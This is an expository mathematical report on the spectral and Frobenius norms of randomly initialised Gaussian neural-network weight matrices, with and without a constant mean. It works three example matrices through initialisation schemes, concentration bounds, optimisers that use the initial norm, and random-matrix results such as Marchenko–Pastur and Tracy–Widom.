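# The Spectral and Frobenius Norms of Gaussian Weight Matrices at Initialisation, With and Without a Constant Mean

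## The two norms and the random matrices they describe

A neural network is a chain of layers, and most of the computation in a layer is matrix multiplication. The layer multiplies a list of n numbers, x, by a table of adjustable numbers, the weight matrix W, to produce m numbers, y = Wx. Output number i is the sum W_i1·x_1 + … + W_in·x_n, so each row of W corresponds to one output and each column to one input. The number of inputs, n, is the layer's fan-in, and the number of outputs, m, is its fan-out. Training adjusts the weights from starting values, which software usually draws at random, independently and from the same distribution, often a Gaussian (a bell curve). Setting these starting values is called initialisation.

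A norm measures the size of a matrix with a single number. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input vector. For a 1024×1024 matrix, the Frobenius norm can be anywhere from 1 to 32 times the spectral norm, and much of the confusion about "large" and "small" weights comes from quoting one norm where the other matters.

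### Singular values and what follows from them

Both norms are functions of the singular values of W. W maps the unit sphere in n dimensions to an ellipsoid, possibly a flattened one, and the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … are the lengths of its semi-axes. Since ‖Wx‖² = xᵀ(WᵀW)x, where ‖x‖ is the ordinary length of a vector, the singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of WᵀW. The number of non-zero singular values is the rank of W, which is at most min(m, n).

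As a 2×2 example, let W have rows (2, 2) and (−1, 1). Then WᵀW has rows (5, 3) and (3, 5), with eigenvalues 8 in the direction (1, 1) and 2 in the direction (1, −1). The singular values of W are therefore √8 ≈ 2.83 and √2 ≈ 1.41. As a check, W maps the unit vectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 to (2.83, 0) and (0, −1.41). It maps the unit circle to an ellipse twice as long as it is wide.

Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, define the spectral norm ‖W‖ as the maximum of ‖Wx‖/‖x‖ over all non-zero x. This is the largest singular value, here 2.83. The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries, here √(4 + 4 + 1 + 1) = √10 ≈ 3.16. The squared singular values also add up to 10, and the two sums are equal for any matrix. The diagonal entries of WᵀW are the squared lengths of the columns of W, so they add up to the sum of all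 squared entries. The diagonal of any square matrix also adds up to the sum of its eigenvalues, and the eigenvalues of WᵀW are the squared singular values of W.

With both norms in terms of singular values, the relation between them takes one line. For a matrix of rank r,

‖W‖ ≤ ‖W‖_F ≤ √r·‖W‖,

because s₁² is one term of the sum s₁² + … + s_r², and no term of that sum exceeds s₁². In the example this reads 2.83 ≤ 3.16 ≤ 4. The left side is an equality when there is only one non-zero singular value, so for matrices of rank one (and trivially for the zero matrix). The right side is an equality when all the non-zero singular values are the same, as they are for a rotation or any multiple of one. Xie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere*, put the right side to practical use: their training method holds the spectral norm of each hidden weight matrix at a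 fixed value, which automatically caps the Frobenius norm too, and on that ground they drop weight decay (the usual device for keeping weights small) from those matrices.

The stable rank, ‖W‖_F²/‖W‖², measures where a matrix sits between the two extremes. It equals 10/8 = 1.25 in the example. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, show that it lies between 1 and the ordinary rank for any non-zero matrix, and describe it as reflecting how fast the singular values fall off from the largest. If each singular value is half the one before, the ordinary rank can be arbitrarily large while the stable rank stays below 4/3. A Gaussian matrix has full rank with probability one whatever its shape or scale, so the ordinary rank is nearly useless for random matrices, but the stable rank can distinguish them.

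Deleting a column can never raise a matrix's ordinary rank, but it can raise the stable rank, as Ipsen and Saibaba show with a simple family of matrices. For example, a 101×101 diagonal matrix with a hundred 1s and a single 10 on the diagonal has a squared Frobenius norm of 200 and a squared spectral norm of 100, so its stable rank is 2. Removing the column that contains the 10 raises the stable rank to 100. A single singular value, if large enough, keeps the stable rank close to 1 however many smaller ones the matrix has.

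### Size per entry, and a warning about notation

Vector length has a drawback when layers differ in width: a vector of a thousand 1s is about 32 units long and a vector of four thousand 1s about 63, though no entry is any bigger. What an activation function (the non-linear step after the multiplication) responds to is the size of the individual entries. The root-mean-square, or RMS, size of a vector with d entries is its length divided by √d, and the corresponding norm for matrices is the largest factor by which W can raise it. Dividing the output length by √m and the input length by √n gives

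RMS-to-RMS norm = max (‖Wx‖/√m)/(‖x‖/√n) = √(n/m)·‖W‖.

*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) states this as a lemma, and *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) uses the RMS-to-RMS norm throughout in place of the spectral norm. The two norms are equal for a square matrix. The RMS-to-RMS norm is half the spectral norm if the matrix has four times as many rows as columns, and twice the spectral norm if the shape is transposed.

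Notation for these norms varies between papers, which matters when copying formulas. Here ‖W‖ without a subscript is the spectral norm, as in *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2020); many papers write ‖W‖₂ instead. That survey, like most of the field, reserves ‖W‖_* for the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values, but Yang and colleagues use ‖W‖_* for the spectral norm. In the 2×2 example the nuclear norm is 4.24 and the spectral norm is 2.83, a difference of about 50%, and the gap grows quickly with dimension. The orientation of the matrix also varies. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, write the input as a row vector to the left of the matrix, which swaps the roles of rows and columns. Transposing a matrix changes neither its spectral nor its Frobenius norm, but it inverts the factor √(n/m).

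### How large the initial weights are

The standard recipes all start from the same calculation. Suppose the weights are independent of each other and of the inputs, with mean zero and variance σ². Each output is a sum of n products, and its variance is n·σ²·E[x²], where E[x²] is the mean squared input. Setting σ² = 1/n keeps the outputs, on average, as large as the inputs. This rule is usually called LeCun initialisation. *Sample Variance Decay in Randomly Initialized ReLU Networks* (2019) credits it, for networks with the S-shaped tanh activation, to *Efficient Backprop* by Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues (1998).

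The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, needs a different constant. It replaces every negative number with zero, so it halves the mean square of an input that is symmetric around zero. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) accounted for this halving in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* and obtained σ² = 2/n. For a convolutional layer, which slides a small filter over an image, n is the number of inputs that feed one output, equal to the filter's area times the number of input channels.

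The factor of two in the variance matters a great deal in very deep plain networks but little in shallow ones, because its effect compounds across layers. With variance 1/n in a ReLU network, the signal shrinks by a factor of √2 at each layer, or about 2,000-fold over 22 layers and 33,000-fold over 30. In experiments by He and colleagues, a 30-layer network trained with 2/n and stalled completely with 1/n. At 22 layers both versions trained, though the one with 2/n began to improve sooner. On a 14-layer network the final error rates were nearly identical, at 33.82% and 33.90%.

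Glorot and Bengio also considered the backward pass, which sends error signals from the outputs back towards the inputs. These signals pass through Wᵀ, so each one is a sum of m products, and keeping their size constant requires σ² = 1/m. No single variance satisfies both conditions unless m = n. As a compromise, they proposed σ² = 2/(m + n) and drew the weights uniformly between −√6/√(m+n) and +√6/√(m+n). The Gaussian version in the software library PyTorch uses this variance multiplied by the square of an optional "gain".

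"Xavier initialisation", named after Glorot's first name, means a variance of 2/(m + n) in PyTorch but 1/n in the comparisons of He and colleagues. Uniform distributions can also cause confusion, because their half-width is easy to mistake for a standard deviation. Before proposing their own scheme, Glorot and Bengio followed the then common practice of drawing weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, which gives a variance of 1/(3n), a third of LeCun's.

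All of these schemes use weights with mean zero. The formula n·σ²·E[x²] requires this, and the halving argument for ReLU also requires the weight distribution to be symmetric around zero. ReLU outputs are never negative, so their mean is positive, but *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021) explains that multiplying them by mean-zero weights restores a mean of zero at the next layer. If the weights had mean μ instead, every output in the layer would receive the same extra term μ(x₁ + … + x_n), and non-negative inputs would not cancel in that sum.

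The mean of zero is an average over random draws, though, and a single network need not look centred. *Sample Variance Decay in Randomly Initialized ReLU Networks* shows that in a deep ReLU network with He's variance, most neurons in the late layers have large positive or negative values that vary only slightly from one input to the next.

### A constant added to every entry

To study what a non-zero mean does, it is convenient to separate it from the randomness. Write

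W = σG + μ11ᵀ,

where G is an m×n matrix of independent standard normal numbers (mean 0, variance 1). The first 1 stands for a column of m ones and the 1ᵀ for a row of n ones, so that 11ᵀ is the m×n matrix with 1 in every position. Each entry of W is then Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Here μ is the mean of the distribution, which is not quite the average of the entries in any particular draw. That average misses μ by a random amount of typical size σ/√(mn).

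The constant part, whose entries all equal μ, maps an input x to μ(x₁ + … + x_n) times the vector of ones. Every output lies on one line, so the matrix has rank one (for μ ≠ 0). Inputs whose entries sum to zero map to zero. The unit input that is stretched most has equal entries of 1/√n, which sum to √n. Its output has m entries of μ√n, and so has length |μ|√(mn). This is the only non-zero singular value, so it is both the spectral norm and the Frobenius norm. Computing the Frobenius norm directly gives the same result, since the squares of the mn entries add up to μ²mn. Both norms also follow from the rule, given by Yang and colleagues, that any product uvᵀ of a column and a row has spectral and Frobenius norms equal to ‖u‖·‖v‖.

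This number, θ = |μ|√(mn), is the mean strength. It grows with the dimensions of the matrix even when μ stays fixed, so a mean too small to notice in any one entry may still give the constant matrix a large spectral norm. In general, θ cannot simply be added to the norm of the random part to get the norm of the full matrix.

### Three example matrices

Three matrices serve as running examples. All have independent Gaussian entries, and μ = 0 unless a non-zero value is given.

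- A is 1024×1024 with σ = 1/32.
- B is 4096×1024, with 4096 outputs and 1024 inputs, and σ = 1/32.
- C is 1024×4096, with 1024 outputs and 4096 inputs, and σ = 1/64.

A has the shape of a layer with as many outputs as inputs. B and C have the shapes of a pair of layers common in transformers, where the first widens the signal fourfold and the second narrows it back. Each σ follows LeCun's rule, σ² = 1/n, so A and B differ only in their number of outputs. C has the shape of B transposed, but each of its outputs sums over four times as many inputs, so the rule halves σ. The other schemes would give these shapes the following standard deviations.

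| Scheme | Variance | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 1/n | 0.0313 | 0.0313 | 0.0156 |
| He | 2/n | 0.0442 | 0.0442 | 0.0221 |
| Glorot | 2/(m+n) | 0.0313 | 0.0198 | 0.0198 |

When μ = 0, both norms of σG are proportional to σ, so multiplying by the ratio of the two σ values converts a result from one scheme to another. For instance, both norms of A, B and C are √2 times as large under He's variance as under LeCun's.

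## Computing the Frobenius norm

The Frobenius norm is easier to predict than the spectral norm because it does not depend on where the entries sit in the matrix. ‖W‖_F is the Euclidean length of the vector containing all mn entries of W, so predicting it only requires knowing how a sum of mn independent squared entries behaves.

### With mean zero

When μ = 0, each entry of W is σ times a standard normal number G_ij, so

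‖W‖_F²/σ² = the sum of all the G_ij².

The squared norm ‖W‖_F², divided by σ², is the sum of the squares of mn independent standard normals, so it has the chi-squared distribution with mn degrees of freedom. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2. The means add, and the variances also add because the entries are independent, so the sum has mean mn and variance 2mn. Therefore ‖W‖_F² has mean σ²mn and standard deviation σ²√(2mn).

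The fluctuations of the norm itself are much smaller. A small change δ in a number near M changes its square root by about δ/(2√M). With M = σ²mn and δ = σ²√(2mn), this comes to σ/√2, and the dimensions cancel. So ‖W‖_F is close to σ√(mn), with a standard deviation of about 0.71σ, whether the matrix has ten thousand entries or a hundred million. (The average of ‖W‖_F is slightly less than σ√(mn), by about σ/(4√(mn)), which is negligible for any real layer.)

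For matrix A, σ√(mn) = 1024/32 = 32, with a standard deviation of 0.02, or 0.07% of the norm. B has the same σ and four times as many entries, so its norm is 64, with the same standard deviation. C has as many entries as B but half the σ, so its norm is 32, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Under LeCun's rule, σ² = 1/n, so σ√(mn) = √m and the norm depends only on the number of outputs. Glorot's rule is symmetric in m and n, so it would give B and C the same norm, 40.5.

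How unlikely are larger deviations? The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives a simple bound for chi-squared variables. Applied to W, it reads

P( |‖W‖_F²/(σ²mn) − 1| ≥ t ) ≤ 2·exp(−mn·t²/8), for 0 < t < 1.

Laurent and Massart give a sharper pair of inequalities. For any x > 0, a chi-squared variable with N degrees of freedom exceeds N + 2√(Nx) + 2x or falls below N − 2√(Nx), each with probability at most e^(−x). The simple bound puts the Frobenius norm of A within 0.17 of 32, except with probability one in a million. The Laurent–Massart inequalities narrow this to 0.12, and the true figure is about 0.11, so a better bound would gain little.

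Theoretical work on neural networks often needs much less than this. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2023), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, study how two-layer networks can fit noisy labels and still classify new data well. Their proof requires the squared norm of the initial weights to be at most 1.5 times its expected value, and they get this from the simple bound. For a matrix the size of A, the chance of a 50% error in the squared norm is below one in 10^14,000 by that bound.

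The same lemma also covers the spectral norm, but for that part Frei and colleagues need a separate theorem about random matrices, and the constant in their result is unspecified. The largest singular value of W depends on the entries in a complicated way, so finding it takes random matrix theory. The sum of the squared singular values equals the sum of the squared entries, so computing the Frobenius norm doesn't require that theory. The chi-squared result is also exact for matrices of every size.

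The Gaussian assumption affects the spread of the Frobenius norm but not its expected square, which is σ²mn for any independent entries with mean zero and variance σ². Uniformly distributed entries, as in Glorot and Bengio's original scheme, have lighter tails than Gaussian ones, so the standard deviation of the norm falls from 0.71σ to 0.45σ. If every entry is +σ or −σ, the norm is always exactly σ√(mn).

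### With a non-zero mean

Now let each entry be μ + σG_ij. Squaring and adding up gives three terms:

‖W‖_F² = σ²·(sum of the G_ij²) + 2μσ·(sum of the G_ij) + μ²mn.

The first is the chi-squared term from before. The last is not random and equals θ², the square of the mean strength. The cross term in the middle averages to zero, because positive and negative G_ij are equally likely, and it has variance 4μ²σ²mn. The expected squared norm is therefore

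mn(σ² + μ²) = σ²mn + θ².

On average, the random part and the constant part combine like the two shorter sides of a right triangle. A small mean therefore has very little effect on the total. For A:

| μ | Mean strength θ | Typical ‖W‖_F | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 32 | 0.022 |
| σ/100 | 0.32 | 32.002 | 0.022 |
| σ/10 | 3.2 | 32.16 | 0.022 |
| σ | 32 | 45.25 | 0.027 |

For the last column, we add the variances of the two random terms, which are uncorrelated, and take the square root as before. The result is σ·√((σ² + 2μ²)/(2σ² + 2μ²)). It rises from 0.71σ at μ = 0 towards σ when the mean is very large, so the norm is about as predictable with a mean as without one.

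‖W‖_F²/σ² now has a noncentral chi-squared distribution, the version of the chi-squared for normal variables with nonzero means. *Multidimensional two-component Gaussian mixtures detection* (2015) quotes the corresponding tail bounds, which it credits to Birgé. These bounds are centred at N + λ instead of N and have N + 2λ instead of N under the square root, where λ = θ²/σ². When μ = σ, they imply that the norm of A is within 0.15 of 45.25, except with probability one in a million.

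The cross term matters only when the mean is tiny. Its typical size, 2σθ, exceeds θ² when θ is below 2σ, which for A means |μ| below σ/512. In this range, adding a constant to a matrix that is already drawn can lower its norm, and does so whenever the constant has the opposite sign to the average entry and less than twice its magnitude.

### What the norm leaves out

A mean of σ/100 shifts the norm of A by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too little to detect from the norm of a single matrix. It is easy to detect from the average entry, whose standard deviation is σ/1024, about a tenth of that mean. The norm of A moves by one standard deviation only when μ reaches about 0.037σ, and even then we cannot distinguish a nonzero mean from a slightly larger σ using the norm alone. With μ = σ, A has a norm of 45.25, the same as it would have with He's variance and zero mean.

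The arrangement of the entries makes no difference either. Consider three 1024×1024 matrices, each with a Frobenius norm of 32:

- the identity matrix, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere;
- the matrix whose entries are all 1/32;
- a typical draw of A.

The identity leaves every vector's length unchanged, so its spectral norm is 1. The constant matrix has rank one, so its spectral norm equals its Frobenius norm, 32. The spectral norm of A lies between these two values, much closer to 1.

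Rearranging the entries of a random matrix can make it close to rank one. Suppose we sort the million or so entries of A from largest to smallest and write them back row by row. The numbers within each row are now nearly equal, so the matrix is close to a column multiplied by a row of ones, and its spectral norm is above 31.9. Its Frobenius norm, average entry and histogram of entries don't change, so any check based only on the distribution of the entries would give the same result for both matrices.

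The Frobenius norm also doesn't show how a nonzero mean affects the spectral norm. A mean of σ/10 raises the Frobenius norm of A by half a percent but the spectral norm by far more.

### The initial norm as a unit of length

Several recent optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates, use the initial Frobenius norm as a reference length for the rest of training. Modern networks rescale their signals between layers, so multiplying a whole weight matrix W by a constant often has little effect on the loss. The loss then depends mainly on the direction of W, treated as a single vector. A step of a given length changes this direction less when W has a larger norm, so if the weights grow during training, the same learning rate changes the direction less and less.

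Hyperball, a method that Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, wrap around existing optimisers, deals with this by holding the norm fixed. It starts from entries with standard deviation 1/√n, records R = ‖W₀‖_F, where W₀ is the initial matrix, and applies the update

W_{t+1} = R·Normalize(W_t − η·R·Normalize(u_t)),

where u_t is the direction proposed by the underlying optimiser, η is the learning rate and Normalize divides a matrix by its Frobenius norm. Each step therefore has length ηR before the matrix returns to norm R. For A, R is 32 to within a fraction of a percent whatever the random seed, and a learning rate of 0.01 gives a step of length 0.32. Spread over all the entries, that is a typical change of σ/100 in each. A non-zero initial mean would go into R as well: with μ = σ, the norm would stay at 45.25 throughout training.

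Wen and colleagues trained language models with 1.2 billion parameters using Hyperball and the optimiser Muon. The standard optimiser AdamW needed 20–30% more training data to reach the same loss. *Puro-2B* (2026), a low-budget language-model training run, used Hyperball and Muon for selected matrices. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) points out that the same learning-rate scale works for both the Muon and the Adam versions because each layer's relative step size is constant.

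Wen and colleagues considered fixing the spectral norm, as Xie and colleagues do, but chose the Frobenius norm partly because it takes less computation. Rescaling takes one pass over the entries, while an exact spectral projection generally takes a full singular value decomposition. Fixing the Frobenius norm controls the spectral norm less tightly, and they suggest a spectral version for cases where a few singular values come to dominate.

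*HyperTransfer* (2026), which compares Hyperball with its underlying optimisers, also measures steps relative to the Frobenius norm, but it writes that norm as ‖·‖, which this report uses for the spectral norm.

Glentis, Li and Hong (2026), in *MuonGS*, ask whether the norm has to stay fixed at all. Muon replaces each non-zero singular value of its proposed update with 1, so a full-rank update has Frobenius norm √p, where p is the smaller of m and n. The first step, relative to the weights, then has size

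α = η√p/‖W₀‖_F.

To evaluate this, they take entries of variance σ²/n, so the initial norm is about σ√m. This is the formula σ√(mn) in different notation, since their σ is √n times the standard deviation of an entry. This norm gives α ≈ (η/σ)·√(p/m), which stays the same as a matrix grows in fixed proportions.

The update has Frobenius norm √1024 = 32 for all three example matrices. A and C also have norm 32, so a learning rate of 0.01 changes them by 1% at the first step. B has norm 64, so it changes by only 0.5%. Practical versions of Muon often correct for shape. The version Wen and colleagues analyse multiplies the update by √(m/n) when m is larger than n. This doubles the update for B, so B also changes by 1% at the first step.

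Glentis and colleagues add up the relative step sizes over training, in units of the first step. With α = 0.01 and a constant learning rate, 10,000 steps at a fixed norm add up to 10,000 units. With plain Muon, the total is guaranteed to reach only about 460 units, because in the worst case every update points directly away from zero and the weights keep growing. Their own method, MuonGS, removes the part of each update that points along W, so the norm can grow only slowly and the guaranteed total is about 8,280 units. The gaps they measured in real training were smaller than these worst-case figures imply. But they estimate that on long runs the fixed-norm version of Muon would need up to about 15% more training data to match the loss of MuonGS, which suggests that the initial norm is more useful as a unit of measurement than as a value at which to fix the norm of the weights.

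In their work on noisy labels, Frei and colleagues also measure weight movement relative to ‖W₀‖_F, but in the opposite regime. They require σ√(mn), the typical initial norm, to be no larger than the learning rate. The first step then moves the weights by at least a constant multiple of ‖W₀‖_F, and this multiple grows with the distance between the two classes in the data.

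## Predicting the spectral norm when the mean is zero

The Frobenius norm of A is 32, but A stretches no input by anything like that factor. Its spectral norm is about 2. In general, for a Gaussian matrix with μ = 0,

‖W‖ ≈ σ(√m + √n).

This gives 2 for A, 3 for B and 1.5 for C. Under LeCun's rule, σ = 1/√n, so the estimate becomes 1 + √(m/n) and depends only on the aspect ratio. Doubling the width of every layer leaves the estimate unchanged but increases the Frobenius norms by a factor of √2.

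The norm is proportional to σ, so we only need to estimate ‖G‖. The estimate is 64 when G has the shape of A and 96 when it has the shape of B or C.

The spectral norm of G is at least roughly √(m+n). To show this, let v be the first column of G divided by its length. The entries of Gᵀv are the dot products of v with the n columns of G. The first entry is the length of the first column, about √m. The other columns are independent of v, so the remaining n − 1 entries are standard normal, and their squares add up to about n − 1. Gᵀv therefore has length about √(m+n−1). Because v is a unit vector and transposing a matrix does not change its spectral norm, ‖G‖ is at least this length. For A, this means that ‖W‖ is at least about 1.41.

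An upper bound is harder, because it has to hold for every direction at once.

### Covering the sphere

The spectral norm of G is the largest value of vᵀGu over all unit vectors u with n entries and v with m entries (for a given u, the best v points along Gu). If u and v are chosen before G is drawn, vᵀGu is a sum of independent normal terms G_ij·v_i·u_j. Its variance is the sum of all the v_i²u_j², which is 1, so it is a standard normal variable and exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million draws. The maximum is as large as 64 only because there are so many pairs to choose from once G is known.

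There are infinitely many pairs of unit vectors, but neighbouring pairs give nearly the same value, so a finite list is enough. An ε-net is a finite set of points on the unit sphere such that every point of the sphere lies within distance ε of one of them. Rudelson and Vershynin (2010) use such nets to bound the norm in *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices*, and they describe the argument as folklore.

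We first bound the size of the net by comparing volumes, following Vershynin (2010), *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices*. We place points on the unit sphere, each at least ε from all the others, until no more fit. These points form an ε-net, because any point further than ε from all of them could still be added. The balls of radius ε/2 around the points do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + ε/2. The volume of a ball in n dimensions is proportional to the nth power of its radius, so there are at most (1 + 2/ε)^n points. With ε = 1/2, this gives at most 5^n points for the inputs and 5^m for the outputs.

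Restricting u and v to the nets can lower the maximum, but ‖G‖ is at most 1/(1−ε)² times the maximum over the nets. For ε = 1/2, this factor is 4.

The last step is a union bound, which says that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. A standard normal number exceeds s with probability at most exp(−s²/2), so the chance that any of the 5^(m+n) pairs exceeds s is at most

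5^(m+n)·exp(−s²/2).

This becomes tiny once s is slightly above √(2·ln 5·(m+n)), or about 1.8√(m+n). Multiplying by 4 gives ‖G‖ ≤ 7.2√(m+n), up to a small margin, with high probability.

The lower bound was √(m+n), so the covering argument gives the right rate of growth for every shape. But the constant is too large, and the bound for A is about 10, five times the true norm. Finer nets lower the constant to 3.0 and the bound for A to 4.3 at the best choice of ε, around 0.07. For smaller ε, the growth of the nets raises the bound more than the reduction in discretisation error lowers it. Much of the remaining loss comes from the union bound, which ignores how closely the values at neighbouring pairs agree.

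The covering argument has the advantage of hardly using the Gaussian distribution. Rudelson and Vershynin assume only that the entries are independent and mean-zero, with tails that fall off at least as fast as Gaussian ones, so the same proof works for uniform and ±1 weights, with a different constant.

### Comparing with an easier maximum

For Gaussian entries, a comparison argument removes the loose constant altogether. Instead of bounding the maximum of vᵀGu directly, it replaces this family of random variables with another whose maximum is easy to compute. Write

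X(u,v) = vᵀGu and Y(u,v) = g·u + h·v,

where g and h are independent vectors of n and m standard normal numbers. To maximise Y, point u along g and v along h. The maximum is ‖g‖ + ‖h‖.

Slepian's inequality is the tool for comparing the two. In the form Vershynin uses, it concerns two families of mean-zero Gaussian variables with the same labels. If the expected squared difference between any two members of the first family is no larger than that between the corresponding members of the second, then the expected maximum of the first family is no larger than that of the second. An extreme case makes this plausible. If all the members of a family are the same variable, their maximum is that variable, so the expected maximum is zero. The more the members differ from one another, the more chances there are for one of them to be large.

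It remains to check the condition. Take two pairs of unit vectors, (u,v) and (u′,v′), and let a = u·u′ and b = v·v′. The expected squared differences are

- 2 − 2ab for X;
- 4 − 2a − 2b for Y.

The second minus the first is 2(1−a)(1−b). Dot products of unit vectors never exceed 1, so this is never negative, and Slepian's inequality applies. It gives

E‖G‖ ≤ E‖g‖ + E‖h‖ ≤ √n + √m.

The final step holds because the average length of a random vector is at most its root-mean-square length, which is √n for g and √m for h. This bound is close to the exact average length, which Davidson and Szarek give for g in *Banach space theory and local operator theory* as √2·Γ((n+1)/2)/Γ(n/2), where Γ is the gamma function. For n = 1024, the exact value is 31.992 and the bound is √n = 32.

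Davidson and Szarek credit the core of this argument to Gordon, who also extended Slepian's inequality from maxima to combinations of maxima and minima. The extension shows that, for m ≥ n, the expected smallest singular value is at least √m − √n. For B, that is (64 − 32)/32 = 1, so B multiplies the length of every input by a factor between about 1 and 3. For a square matrix, the bound is zero and therefore uninformative. The comparison also works when the lengths of u and v are measured with non-Euclidean norms, a generalisation usually credited to Chevet, though the constants are then often less sharp.

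### A ceiling for every size and shape

An average says little about a single draw unless the draws stay close to it. Here they do, because no small group of entries has much influence on the norm. If we add a matrix D to G, the spectral norm changes by at most ‖D‖, which is at most ‖D‖_F. So if we treat G as a point in a space of mn dimensions, moving the point by a distance d changes ‖G‖ by at most d. Any function of independent standard normal numbers with this property exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most exp(−t²/2), however many numbers there are. Together with the bound on the mean, this gives the Davidson–Szarek bound:

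P(‖G‖ ≥ √m + √n + t) ≤ exp(−t²/2), for every t > 0.

The bound has no unspecified constants and holds for matrices of any size, whether 3×5 or 4096×1024. For a 1×1 matrix, it becomes P(|G₁₁| ≥ 2 + t) ≤ exp(−t²/2), which is true but loose.

Sources state this bound under different conventions, which can cause errors when copying it. Davidson and Szarek give the entries variance 1/n, where n is the larger dimension, so their exponent is −nt²/2 and their t is smaller than the t here by a factor of √n. Vershynin uses standard normal entries but has 2·exp(−t²/2) on the right-hand side, because that version also bounds the smallest singular value.

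For W = σG, the ceiling on the spectral norm is σ(√m + √n + t). With t = 5.26, the probability of exceeding it is at most one in a million, and the ceilings for A, B and C are 2.17, 3.17 and 1.59. Because t does not depend on matrix size, the margin it adds shrinks relative to the estimate as matrices grow. The margin is 26% of the estimate for a 100×100 matrix, 8% for A and 2% for a 16,384×16,384 matrix.

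The bound is weak for small deviations. Rudelson and Vershynin point out that their two-sided version is meaningless for t below 1, because the right-hand side then exceeds 1. For a matrix the size of A, ‖G‖ has a standard deviation of about 0.25, so its ordinary variation falls within that range. The bound does have the right form for very large t. The norm of a matrix is at least the magnitude of any one of its entries, so a single very large entry can produce a huge norm, and the probability of such an entry falls off like a Gaussian tail. Small deviations come from many entries lining up slightly, and they follow a different law.

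### The bulk of the singular values

We have bounded ‖G‖ above by √m + √n and below by √(m+n). To see that the upper bound is the accurate one, we need to know how the other singular values are distributed.

The Marchenko–Pastur law describes them. Suppose that m ≥ n and that both dimensions grow while the ratio n/m approaches a number y. Rudelson and Vershynin state the law for the eigenvalues of GᵀG/m, which are the squared singular values of G divided by m. A histogram of these eigenvalues approaches the density

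√((b−x)(x−a)) / (2πxy), for a ≤ x ≤ b,

with a = (1−√y)² and b = (1+√y)². Outside this interval the density is zero. Multiplying the upper end by m and taking the square root gives

√m·(1 + √(n/m)) = √m + √n,

the same value as the comparison argument. In the same way, the lower end becomes √m − √n. For W, both ends are multiplied by σ, so the bulk runs from σ(√m−√n) to the bulk edge, σ(√m+√n). If m < n, we apply the law to the transpose.

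The 1024 singular values of B therefore fill the range from 1 to 3, and the 1024 non-zero singular values of C fill the range from 0.5 to 1.5. C has 4096 inputs, so it also sends a 3072-dimensional subspace of inputs to zero.

The square case is simpler. With σ = 1/√n, substituting s = √x turns the density into √(4−s²)/π for s between 0 and 2, a quarter of an ellipse. About 61% of the singular values of A are below 1, and only about 14 of the 1024 are above 1.9. So A shrinks most of its right singular vectors, even though its largest stretch is by a factor of 2.

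The law rules out a norm clearly below the edge, because a positive fraction of the singular values lies within any fixed distance of the edge. It does not rule out a norm clearly above the edge, because it describes only fractions of the singular values, and a single value of 10 among 1024 would barely change the histogram. The Davidson–Szarek bound excludes this case for Gaussian matrices, so ‖G‖/(√m+√n) approaches 1 as both dimensions grow in a fixed ratio. The Bai–Yin theorem gives the corresponding limit for other distributions of the entries.

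### Correcting for finite size

The norm of a finite matrix is usually a little below the edge. The density of the singular values of A falls to zero like a square root at 2, so the expected number of values above 2 − δ is about 1024·(4/(3π))·δ^(3/2) for small δ. This reaches 1 at δ ≈ 0.017. We therefore expect the largest singular value to lie within a distance of that order from 2, and to vary by a similar amount from draw to draw. For an n×n matrix, the same calculation gives a distance proportional to n^(−2/3). Davidson and Szarek make this estimate for symmetric matrices and note that it matches the size of the fluctuations known from exact results.

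Johnstone (2001), in *On the distribution of the largest eigenvalue in principal components analysis*, turned the rough estimate into an exact limit. Let L be the largest eigenvalue of GᵀG, so that ‖G‖ = √L. For m ≥ n, define a centre and a scale,

c = (√(m−1) + √n)²,

w = (√(m−1) + √n)·(1/√(m−1) + 1/√n)^(1/3).

As the matrix grows in fixed proportions, the distribution of (L − c)/w approaches the Tracy–Widom law of order 1. If m < n, m and n are swapped in both formulas. Using m − 1 in place of m is motivated by the proof, and Johnstone found that it clearly improves the approximation for small matrices. For A, this change lowers the predicted norm by only 0.0005.

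The Tracy–Widom law has no elementary formula. The probability of a value at or below s is

F₁(s) = exp( −½·∫ [q(x) + (x−s)·q(x)²] dx ),

where the integral runs from s to infinity and q solves the differential equation q″ = xq + 2q³, with q(x) approaching the Airy function for large x. In practice one looks the values up, as for the normal distribution. The law has mean −1.21 and standard deviation 1.27, and it is asymmetric: the probability of very large values falls off like exp(−⅔s^(3/2)), and that of very negative ones much faster, like exp(−|s|³/24).

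For A, with m = n = 1024, the calculation goes as follows.

- The centre is c = (31.984 + 32)² = 4094.0.
- The scale is w = 63.984 × 0.3969 = 25.4.
- L has mean 4094.0 − 1.21 × 25.4 = 4063.3 and standard deviation 1.27 × 25.4 = 32.3.
- ‖G‖ = √L is therefore about 63.74, with standard deviation 32.3/(2 × 63.74) = 0.25.
- Dividing by 32 gives ‖A‖ = 1.992 ± 0.008.

The limiting value of 2 is one standard deviation above the mean, and fewer than one draw in five exceeds it. According to Johnstone's table of the law, 98% of draws of A should have norms between 1.975 and 2.012. The same steps give 2.993 ± 0.007 for B and 1.496 ± 0.004 for C.

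For square matrices with σ = 1/√n, the correction shrinks quickly with size:

| Matrix | Predicted norm (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| 64×64 | 1.94 ± 0.05 |
| 256×256 | 1.979 ± 0.020 |
| 1024×1024 | 1.992 ± 0.008 |
| 4096×4096 | 1.997 ± 0.003 |

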